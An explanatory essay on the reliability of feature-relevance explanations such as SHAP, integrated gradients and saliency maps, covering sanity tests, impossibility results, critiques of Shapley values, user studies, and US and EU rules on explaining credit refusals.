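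They then compared the two kinds of network on X-rays without a tag, as an analyst unaware of the cue might. The maps differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for these three methods. But a difference between maps doesn't show that a missing tag caused it, and such an analyst has no clean network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

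Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject a faulty model. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned and used a different kind of explanation, which measures how much the model relies on a concept the user names.

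### When the answer key is wrong for the score

A known answer is useful for checking a score only if both measure the same thing. Kantz and colleagues used a furnace simulation to compare explanations with the true slopes of a process. Random data gave results of about 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a result near 0.55 is no better than chance.

Their calculation also penalizes correct Shapley values. To put all scores on a common scale, it multiplies each one by the variable's value, then rescales the scores for each case to run from 0 to 1. For the model x1 + x2 at (1, −2), with averages of 0, the true slopes are (1, 1), which become (1, −2) and then (1, 0). The Shapley values are (1, −2), which already include the variables' values. Multiplying again gives (1, 4), which becomes (0, 1), the worst possible result. The poor results that Kantz and colleagues report for SHAP therefore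 don't show that it calculated Shapley values incorrectly.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, test for a different fault, which they call explanatory inversion. They suspect that some methods give relevance to anything correlated with the output, whether or not the model used it. They add a cue, a multiple of the model's output plus noise, to the cases to be explained. The model was trained without this cue, so any relevance the cue receives should be a mistake. They report that LIME and SHAP are prone to this. Their remedy, which checks how stable the scores are under small changes, reduced inversion by only 1.8% on average on synthetic data.

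The idea is sound if the planted cue leaves the predictions unchanged, which the analyst should confirm first. The summary score is harder to accept. One of its two parts, R, is the correlation between changes in a variable's relevance and changes in the output when the variable changes. The formula counts a high R as inversion, although one passage in the text describes it as a sign of less inversion. For the model 2·x1, the correct Shapley value is 2·x1, which changes exactly as the output does, so R is 1. Even if the other part is perfect, the inversion score is √(1/2), or about 0.71 on a scale where 1 is the worst.

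Fully synthetic tests avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher controls both the data and the network. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses such tests and acknowledges that its settings may look primitive compared with real data and networks. Failing such a test reveals a problem with the method, but a method that passes may still fail on a real network.

### Why the tests disagree

In the toy model, two correct sets of scores can get opposite results. The table uses the case (1, 2, 0), noise of 0.2 and a replacement value of 0. Lower numbers are better in both rows.

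| Test | Derivatives (2, 0, 6) | Shapley values (2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.014 | 1.45 |
| Average output during deletion | 0.67 | 0 |

Derivatives do best on the first test because they predict the effect of small changes. Shapley values do best on the second because they rank x1 first, and removing x1 makes the output 0. Derivatives rank x3 first, but x3 is already 0, so replacing it with 0 doesn't change the output.

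Guided backpropagation shows the same problem in real networks. It failed the randomisation test and did no better than random pixels in ROAR. Yet Binder and colleagues found that it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when they covered parts of an image with a blurred copy. In the planted-tag experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, it matched the ideal map best, at 0.81, but also produced the strongest false alarms; a method that highlights conspicuous shapes will highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it.

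New tests can also give accurate explanations poor scores. The test in Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* masks parts of an image at random and checks whether the parts that most affect the prediction also most affect the explanation. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so masking never changes it. The gradient would therefore show no consistency, even though it gives the model's slopes exactly.

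### Why looking right is not a check

People often judge a heat map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at. This tests whether the map is plausible, but a model can reach the right answer for reasons no person would use. If a network detects cancer from a hospital's watermark, a map that highlights the tumour looks better than one that highlights the watermark, but it misrepresents how the network works. In the earlier pneumonia example, a doctor would have expected asthma to raise the predicted risk, and a score that matched this expectation would have hidden the model's dangerous mistake.

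An unfaithful map can also look convincing. The input digit was still visible in integrated-gradients maps from a network trained on random labels, and Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2018 that an analyst could mistake such maps for genuine explanations. A developer can also deliberately build a model whose scores hide a variable it uses.

### A minimum set of checks

1. Test the scores by changing the input in the way the scores describe. For slopes, make small changes. For shares of a prediction, switch variables to their reference values, some of them in groups so that redundant variables don't hide each other. Include some low-scoring variables, since a missed variable can do as much harm as a false alarm.
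2. Run the same test on random scores and on a ranking that ignores the model, such as an edge detector for images. If the method doesn't beat both, its scores haven't shown any knowledge of the model.
3. Randomise all the model's weights and recompute the scores with their signs. If they barely change, don't use them to look for faults in the model.
4. Do what Zhou and colleagues call a "dry run". Train the same kind of model on randomly labelled data with a planted cue, and see whether the method finds it. Try a faint cue as well as an obvious one.
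5. Add the cue to cases for a model that doesn't use it, and see whether the method highlights it anyway.
6. If the claim is about information in the data, retrain without the high-scoring variables. Report the result separately, because it describes new models.

An analyst who already suspects a particular cue can test it more quickly without relevance scores, by running the model on the same cases with and without the cue and comparing the predictions.

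## What a score leaves unsaid about the model

A relevance score may not show how the model would respond to a change in its inputs, even if the score is correct, stable and faithful. This is why Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call feature relevance an indirect method. Many different models share the same list of scores, because the list has only one number per variable, while a model has an output for every combination of its inputs.

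### Different models with the same scores

Take two models with a single variable, x and 3x − 2x², and explain the case x = 1 with a baseline of 0.

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Output of 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1.125 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |

Both models' outputs are 1 higher at the case than at the baseline. Because x is the only variable, completeness requires its score to equal the whole difference, so Shapley values and integrated gradients both give x a score of 1 in each model. But at x = 1 the first model's slope is +1 and the second's is −1. If x were an applicant's number of open accounts, opening another would raise her rating under the first model and lower it under the second.

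The toy model has the same problem. At (1, 2, 0), every model of the form 2·x1 + c·x2·x3 has Shapley values of (2, 0, 0) with a baseline of zero. Raising x3 to 0.5 raises the output from 2 to 5 if c is 3, lowers it to −1 if c is −3, and leaves it unchanged if c is 0. Global scores also fail to distinguish c = 3 from c = −3. Both models have the same Sobol indices, Shapley effects and mean absolute SHAP values, although high values of x2 and x3 together raise the output when c is 3 and lower it when c is −3.

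Adding a second kind of score narrows down the possible models. The derivative with respect to x3 is 6 in one of these models and −6 in the other. But the derivative describes the model only near the case, and the analyst has to know which extra score to compute.

### A limit on what scores can guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a rich class of models, there are always two with the same scores that differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. This is a stronger result than the existence of two models with the same scores, which they accept can always be found because any summary loses information.

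They treat the user's question as a test. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as one variable increases near a case, and she sees only the scores. If she answers "falls" for a model that falls, that is a hit, and if she answers "falls" for a model that rises, that is a false alarm. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The scoring method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Linearity need only hold for models that are sums of one-variable functions.
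- The variable can take a continuous range of values around the case, and some of the reference values lie outside the neighbourhood she is asking about. One training case outside it is enough.
- The class of models is rich. It includes models that behave in either way inside the neighbourhood and continue as straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Under these assumptions, the hit rate she can guarantee for every model in the class is no higher than her worst false-alarm rate, so she can guarantee no better than she could by tossing a coin.

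The proof constructs the two models:

1. Consider only models that use this one variable. Linearity and completeness then force its score to equal the output at the case minus the average output over the reference values.
2. Fix how the model behaves near the case, then bend it outside the neighbourhood. This changes the average output over the reference values, so the score can be any number at all.
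3. Do this once for a rising model and once for a falling one, and choose the bends so that both get the same score.
4. The analyst sees identical scores, so she answers "falls" equally often for both. Her hit rate on one model equals her false-alarm rate on the other.

For example, suppose the case is x = 1, the neighbourhood runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and the baseline is x = 0. The model f = x rises near the case and has a score of 1. A second model equals 1.5x up to 0.8 and 2 − x after that. It falls near the case, but its score is also 1. A third model equals 4 − 4x up to 0.8 and x after that. It matches the first model throughout the neighbourhood, but its score is −3.

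Similar constructions work for other questions, such as whether the output responds to a variable at all. A Shapley value close to zero doesn't guarantee that the variable has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine, in which Liu and co-authors used Shapley values to study the eligibility criteria of cancer trials. They took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how the treatment affects survival.

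Earlier impossibility results were narrower than the newer theorem, which applies to any case. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Fokkema and co-authors showed that scores that change smoothly from case to case can lead to wrong advice near a model's decision boundary.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no way of reading the scores works for every model in a rich class, but it doesn't show that scores are usually wrong for the models people train. An analyst who knows more about the model can do better. For instance, if the model is linear, dividing a variable's score by its distance from the baseline gives the slope exactly.

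A nearby baseline also helps, because the theorem applies only to baselines outside the neighbourhood. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the score for 3x − 2x² at x = 1 is 1 − 1.08 = −0.08. Dividing by the distance of 0.1 gives −0.8, which has the right sign and is close to the true slope of −1.

The theorem also does not make the scores wrong as shares of a difference in output, since 3x − 2x² is 1 higher at x = 1 than at x = 0.

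Bilodeau and colleagues study how often the sign of the score misleads in a very simple class of models, a·xⁿ − x, where a is a standard normal random number and the case being explained is x = 1. They state that the score and the slope have different signs for at least a quarter of these models if xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1 over the reference values.

That condition is not quite enough. With n = 2 and reference values of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, the signs differ for about 31% of the models. With 0.8 as the only reference value, the average of x² is still 0.64, but the signs differ for only about 2%. The claim holds if the reference values average 0, which puts them, on average, well away from the case. Even in this class, the risk depends heavily on the choice of reference.

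Gradients are better than SHAP and integrated gradients for very local questions because they don't depend on a reference. In a neighbourhood small enough that the model is almost linear, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to the variable. SHAP and integrated gradients don't guarantee this if the reference lies outside the neighbourhood, however small it is. But gradients become unreliable for changes large enough that the model is no longer close to linear.

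### How the scores did on trained networks

Because the theorem covers models that training might never produce, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables on subjects such as wine, credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test cases per network.

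They tested whether the scores could predict if raising a variable would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually responsive to that variable. To find the right answers, they moved one variable at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range on either side of its value in the case, and recorded the outputs.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, so that slopes described them well over a wider range.

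The first of these tests put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage by using the rule that raising a variable would help if its score was above some threshold. In the linear model 2x, where x averages 0, the score at x = −1 is −2, although raising x increases the output. The sign of the score therefore gives the wrong direction for every below-average value, even though the scores determine the slope exactly in this model. Bilodeau and colleagues chose this rule because researchers interpret scores this way in published work, so the experiment is a fair test of that practice, but it is weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information.

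This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each variable's minimum as the baseline than with zero, which was the average after rescaling. No value is below the minimum, so the score then has the same sign as the average slope between the baseline and the case.

### The charge that SHAP credits irrelevant variables

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raised the earlier objection that Shapley values can rank logically irrelevant variables above relevant ones. They call a variable relevant if its value belongs to a minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction.

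One function in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* works like an alarm with a switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds (output 1) if it is switched on and exactly one sensor has failed. When it is on and all three sensors work, it is silent (output 0). The working sensors guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off, so the sensors are relevant and the switch is irrelevant.

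To compute the Shapley values, we assume that each of the four inputs is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The alarm then sounds in 3 of the 16 combinations, for an average output of 0.19. Learning that the switch is on doubles the chance of an alarm, unless we already know that all the sensors work. The switch gets a score of 0.17 and each sensor gets −0.12, so the irrelevant variable has the largest score.

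The proposed correction keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value of a coalition to 1 if its features' values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the alarm example, only coalitions that contain all three sensors have a value of 1, so the corrected scores are 1/3 for each sensor and 0 for the switch.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an even smaller example. This version of it has two variables and explains the case (1, 1):

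| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting x1 to 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1 is the only relevant variable. But its Shapley value is 0, because learning x1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, learning it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and the two contributions cancel. The irrelevant variable, x2, gets 0.25. If we replace the top row with −599 and 201, x1 still gets 0 and x2 gets 100, although the prediction for the case is the same and x1 = 1 still guarantees it.

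This works for the same reason as Bilodeau and colleagues' proof. SHAP averages over inputs far from the case being explained, so changing the model there changes the scores. The top row contains only cases where x1 has a different value.

To answer the objection that such tables are artificial, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) use continuous models with limited steepness in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They first described these models in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024). The only relevant variable still gets a score of zero. The examples show that the problem can occur in smooth models, but not how often training produces it.

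### Whether the definition of relevance is the right one

A defender of SHAP can reply that the argument assumes a different notion of relevance. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading if a relevant variable gets zero or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score, so the corrected scores cannot mislead under their definition. But SHAP values were meant to measure changes in the expected output, and learning that the alarm is switched on raises the probability that it will sound. The switch also matters because, if a sensor failed, the alarm would sound only if the switch was on.

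The reply is weaker for the two-variable table, where changing x1 from 1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing x2 does nothing. SHAP gives the wrong answer about which variable this prediction depends on, whether judged by the logical definition or by a direct test.

The corrected scores leave out different information, such as how much each term contributes to the output. For the toy model at (1, 2, 0), fixing x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 guarantees an output of 2, and no smaller set does, so the corrected scores are (1/2, 0, 1/2). x3 gets 1/2 because its value of 0 keeps the interaction switched off, whereas the usual Shapley values of (2, 0, 0) give it 0. At (1, 2, 1), all three values must be fixed to guarantee the output of 8, so each variable gets 1/3, even though the interaction contributes 6 and x1 only 2.

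For numerical outputs, the analyst must also choose how large a change counts as a different prediction. Suppose a model is 100·x1 + x2, both variables range from −1 to 1, and the case being explained is (0, 0). If changes of up to 0.5 don't count, both variables are necessary and each gets a score of 1/2. If changes of up to 1 don't count, fixing x1 alone is enough to keep the prediction the same, and the scores are (1, 0). Neither result shows that x1's effect is 100 times as large as x2's.

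The logical approach has a clear advantage when the classes have no numerical order, since there is no sensible average of "cat", "dog" and "horse". SHAP users usually avoid this problem by explaining the model's score for one class. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) adds that two trees that compute the same function always get the same corrected scores. Exact Shapley values also have this property if the reference distribution is the same.

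### Comparing SHAP with the corrected scores

Checking whether a set of values guarantees a prediction requires considering every possible input, which is impractical for a complex model. Marques-Silva and colleagues built a tool called nuSHAP that checks only a sample of inputs. It treats a set of values as sufficient if every sampled input with those values gets the same prediction, and it estimates the corrected scores by averaging over random orders of the variables. The guarantee covers only the sampled inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that a poor sample may not represent the model.

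They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using the same samples for both tools. Their measure of overlap gives most weight to the top three places and ignores everything below fifth. The table shows four of the datasets. The last column shows the average overlap between two random rankings, calculated with the same formula.

| Dataset | Variables | Average overlap | Random rankings |
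|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Adult (census records) | 14 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Spambase (emails) | 57 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| MNIST (digit images) | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average overlap between the two tools was higher than random rankings would give on every dataset except MNIST, so Marques-Silva and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is "essentially no correlation" between them. With their settings, the first five places can add up to at most 0.97. That was the highest overlap on the two datasets where they were surprised that it never reached 1, so some of the rankings there may have matched completely.

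Still, the two tools often disagree, which is expected because their scores measure different things. Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The case for reassessment is strongest where researchers took a score near zero to mean that a variable had no influence, and weaker where they only described how a prediction differed from the average.

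Criticism of SHAP has also reached database research. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) studies how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer. It discusses this criticism and suggests other measures based on the Shapley value.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind model class reliance, takes a more radical view. According to Madsen and colleagues, she argued in 2019 that using a black box for important decisions is too risky because only models designed to be explained can be explained faithfully. She also disputes the claim that interpretable models must be less accurate.

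The many-models problem supports her first point. A reader can work out the effect of any change from the formula 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, but not from the scores (2, 0, 0) alone. But the formula doesn't determine which variable is most important, so a reader who wants a ranking must still choose a measure.

Madsen and colleagues raise two practical objections. First, many companies lack the expertise to design their own interpretable models, so they must choose between basic ones, such as decision trees, which often aren't competitive, and ready-made networks. Second, many models that researchers call interpretable are only partly so. For example, one kind of network answers questions by running a readable sequence of steps, such as "find", "filter" and "find the largest number", but each step is a small black box, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

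Interpretable models may be preferable for critical decisions, while relevance scores can be useful when someone will verify the result. In drug discovery, for example, scores can highlight regions of a genome that may be responsible for producing a protein. They don't prove the connection, but they help scientists choose which experiments to run.

The best defence of relevance scores is that they are a screening tool, which matters most when nobody knows what to look for. A fairness test compares groups that the analyst has already defined, and the law may restrict the collection of attributes such as race or disability. Scores can draw attention to something unexpected, such as a recruitment model that responds to the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club".

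Madsen and colleagues also describe a hospital that accepted only candidates with programming experience for a job entering patient data, and a clerical job for which applicants were rejected if they didn't mention floor-buffing. Researchers found these faults by investigating hiring practices. The examples show that such faults exist, but not that relevance scores would have revealed them.

False alarms in screening are acceptable if a second test follows, but a variable that screening misses may never get that test. An analyst who screened the toy model at (1, 2, 0) with Shapley values would keep x1 and drop x3, the variable with the steepest slope. Using a second kind of score, such as the derivative, reduces this risk. Screening also gives little protection against hidden cues, which heat maps often fail to reveal to someone who isn't looking for them.

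### Querying the model directly

For the second test, an analyst who wants to know what happens when a variable changes can simply change it and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it.

They calculate how many runs this takes for a possible watermark covering ten pixels. The analyst wants to know whether changing the pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and she knows that the output never changes faster than the inputs. About 20,000 runs on randomly chosen values would detect this sensitivity more than 90% of the time, and would never falsely flag a model that ignores the pixels. At 1,000 predictions a second, this takes 20 seconds.

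Most of these runs are needed because the method searches all ten pixels at once. For a single variable, each random value has a 40% chance of revealing the effect under the paper's formula, so five runs detect it 92% of the time. Four evenly spaced values always reveal an effect of 1%, because every point in the range is within 0.625% of a tested value or the original case, and the output can't change by more than 0.625% over that distance.

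These guarantees require a known limit on how steep the model can be, and that limit is rarely known for a large network. Without it, a narrow spike could lie between any two tested values. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so searching all combinations of 100 pixels is impossible. Comparing the same photograph with and without a suspected watermark avoids this search.

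### Response curves

A response curve plots the model's output as one variable moves through its range while the others stay fixed at their values for the case. The opening table contains six points from two such curves, x and 3x − 2x². Both models have a score of 1, but the curves show that the second model's output peaks at x = 0.75 and then falls.

For the toy model at (1, 2, 0), the curve for x1 is the line 2·x1, the curve for x2 is flat at 2, and the curve for x3 is the line 2 + 6·x3. These curves show that changing x3 alone changes the output and changing x2 alone does not, but they don't show that x2 would have a slope of 3 if x3 were raised to 1. To find interactions, the analyst has to change two variables together or draw the curves for several cases.

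Averaging the curves over the population would hide this interaction. The average curve for x2, its partial dependence, is flat at 0, because the rising and falling curves cancel. Plotting a sample of individual curves is therefore better than plotting only their average.

Response curves can take less computation than the scores. With 20 values per variable, the 12-variable bicycle-rental model needs 240 runs for one day. Covering all 66 pairs of variables, with 400 combinations each, takes 26,400 runs. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, 20 runs per variable gave the right answers, while each SHAP explanation for the tabular data took 50,000 runs, combining 500 sampled coalitions with 100 reference cases.

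Curves have some of the same weaknesses as scores. When variables are correlated, parts of a curve describe impossible cases, such as a ten-year-old surgeon, although the analyst can mark where the data end, which isn't possible with a single number. An image with 10,000 pixels would also need 10,000 curves, which is too many to read, but scores can help choose a few to draw.

### Studying the internal computation

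Scores, queries and curves describe how outputs depend on inputs, but not the steps in between. A network could compute the toy model's interaction by multiplying x2 by x3 and then by 3. It could also square the sum and the difference of x2 and x3, subtract the second square from the first and multiply by 3/4. Both methods give the same result for every input, so their exact Shapley values, derivatives and response curves are also the same.

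The steps in a model's computation matter because nobody can test every input. An analyst who knows how a network multiplies can work out what it will do with numbers no one has tried. The steps can also help explain mistakes that relevance scores can't, such as a language model's errors in arithmetic.

Mechanistic interpretability studies these internal steps by identifying parts of a network that do a particular job. Madsen and colleagues mention a group of neurons in a language model that copies content from earlier in the text. They caution that such findings may not be directly useful for the tasks people give a model, but can reveal the model's limits and help researchers design better models. Researchers also need to test claims about a component directly. If a group of neurons does the copying, disabling it should stop the copying and leave unrelated abilities largely intact.

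## Reporting scores to people who act on them

Many people who use relevance scores didn't compute them. A manager may approve a model based on a colleague's SHAP chart, and a rejected applicant may receive a short list of reasons derived from the scores. Neither can redo the calculation, so they depend on how the report explains the scores.

### How data scientists read the charts

Even specialists misread these charts. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists using two tools. One was SHAP, applied to a model built from decision trees. The other plotted a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per variable and so needs no separate explanation.

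The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task based on US census data. The model predicted who earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as analysts sometimes do when ages are missing. The model therefore learned to associate being 38 with high earnings. Eleven other data scientists then used one of the tools and a printed tutorial to explore the data and the model, and answered questions that pointed towards each problem.

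| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer recorded under three names | 1 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the data, got a result for age that matched SHAP's, and reported complete confidence. But the test used the same altered ages as the model, so it couldn't have exposed the error.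 The model did have a spike at that age, but it was a mistake to accept the spike as a fact about incomes.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, with 46 to 51 in each of four groups. Two groups saw charts from SHAP and two saw charts from the GAM. For one of the two groups using each tool, the researchers rearranged the variable names so that the least important variables appeared most important. People who saw these false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but just as confident that the explanation was reasonable. Few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. About two thirds of participants rated the model above neutral for readiness to deploy, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the real and false charts.

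The survey compared eight outcomes in five ways without correcting for multiple tests, so about two of the 40 comparisons could look significant by chance. The drop in confidence in the model is too strong to dismiss as chance. The lack of other differences is weaker evidence, because small effects can go undetected in groups of this size. GAM users also read their charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users, but the two tools explained different models, so the charts may not be the only reason.

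Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the survey can't show whether people would have done better without one. The 2026 fraud-review study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues made that comparison and found that Shapley scores raised participants' confidence without improving their performance. More confidence is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has helped. A better test is to give people cases with known faults, some with scores and some without, and count how many faults they find.

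Some of the confusion came from missing information on the charts. Participants didn't know what the numbers measured, and many didn't notice that the charts used different scales. SHAP values for a classifier are often in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an outcome occurs and the probability that it doesn't. A SHAP value of +0.5 in log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 62%, but from 5% to only 8%. A chart should therefore state its unit, and a report for non-specialists should also give the change in probability for the case in question.

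### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its reasons or explain how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score.

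The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of these rules. As of August 2026, its *Comment for 1002.9* required the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

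The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A list of variable names can therefore meet the requirement without scores if the names are specific and the list is accurate.

Relevance scores are useful only if the model made the decision. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give bankruptcy as the reason, whatever the model's scores are. If the applicant passed the model's test but failed a later review by a loan officer, the reasons must come from that review. A separate law requires lenders to disclose the key factors that a credit bureau supplies with the bureau's credit score, but those factors don't replace the lender's own reasons for the refusal.

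### How the comparison group changes the reasons

The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

These two averages can produce different reasons. The table shows an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100, where a higher score is better and more debt earns fewer points.

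| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 22 | −2 | 40 | −20 |
| Debt | 20 | 32 | −12 | 25 | −5 |
| Income | 25 | 26 | −1 | 35 | −10 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 21 | −6 | 18 | −3 |
| Total | 80 | 101 | −21 | 118 | −38 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison produces debt and length of residence, while the second produces payment history and income. In this example, people who just passed also had poor payment histories but made up for them with low debts, so the applicant's payment history hardly stands out beside theirs. The two lists have no reason in common, even though both follow from a method that the CFPB's interpretation accepts.

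The first comparison, with applicants who passed, is usually more helpful to someone who wants to know what separated her from approval. It also always gives at least one reason, because her total is lower than theirs, so she must score lower on at least one factor. The second comparison, with the average applicant, can give no reason when most applicants are refused. If the average total were only 70, her total of 80 would be above average, and she might not be below average on any factor.

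Even a helpful list may not tell the applicant how to get approved. If she closed the gaps for debt and length of residence, her score would rise by 18 points to 98, and she would still be refused.

On a scorecard, each gap is also the factor's Shapley value with that group as the reference, because the model only adds up points. A forest or neural network has interactions, so it has no separate points for each factor. A lender could use Shapley values to get a comparable list:

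1. Explain the score that the lender compares with the pass mark, and use applicants who just passed as the reference.
2. Use marginal replacement, because the reasons may include only factors that the lender actually scored.
3. Combine columns that describe the same factor, such as late payments in each of the last twelve months.
4. Keep the factors that lowered the applicant's score, and order them by size.
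5. Test the leading factors by changing them to values from the reference group, both separately and together, and running the model again.
6. Name the principal factors in words that match what the model used. If it used the number of recent loan applications, "credit history" is too vague.

The CFPB's interpretation doesn't mention Shapley values, but it allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. This is easy to check for a scorecard but not for a model with interactions, which has no separate factor points to compare. The limit of about four reasons also means that, if the fourth and fifth factors are nearly tied, random error in the estimates may decide which one the applicant sees, so it is safer to mention both.

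### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars about applying these rules to complex models. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, 2022) stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. A note in the circular warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate them, and that this may be impossible for some models.

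Many lenders use sample forms with a checklist of reasons to notify applicants of a refusal. In Circular 2023-03, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to rely on that checklist when its reasons don't accurately and specifically describe why they refused the applicant.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and says the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them. The CFPB's web page for Circular 2023-03 now shows only its title and a message that the content has been archived.

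The withdrawal removed the CFPB's explanation of how the rules apply to complex models, but it didn't change Regulation B. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. The demand to validate post-hoc explanations is no longer official guidance, but a lender that hasn't tested its explanations will struggle to show that its reasons are accurate. The risk of enforcement may be lower, since the CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to what the law requires. In the same notice, the CFPB pointed out that state authorities and other federal regulators have overlapping powers.

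The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes the CFPB's final rule amending Regulation B, published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The rule's three major changes remove liability for disparate impact, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict lending programmes aimed at particular groups. None of these changes concerns the statement of reasons.

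The first change does affect another use of relevance scores, which is checking whether a model indirectly relies on sex or race. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders may still want to check their models, but the rule gives them less reason to do so.

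### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this right requires in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that her credit score was good.

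An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data it used and how.

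The press release adds that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. Giving her only the algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. If the company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

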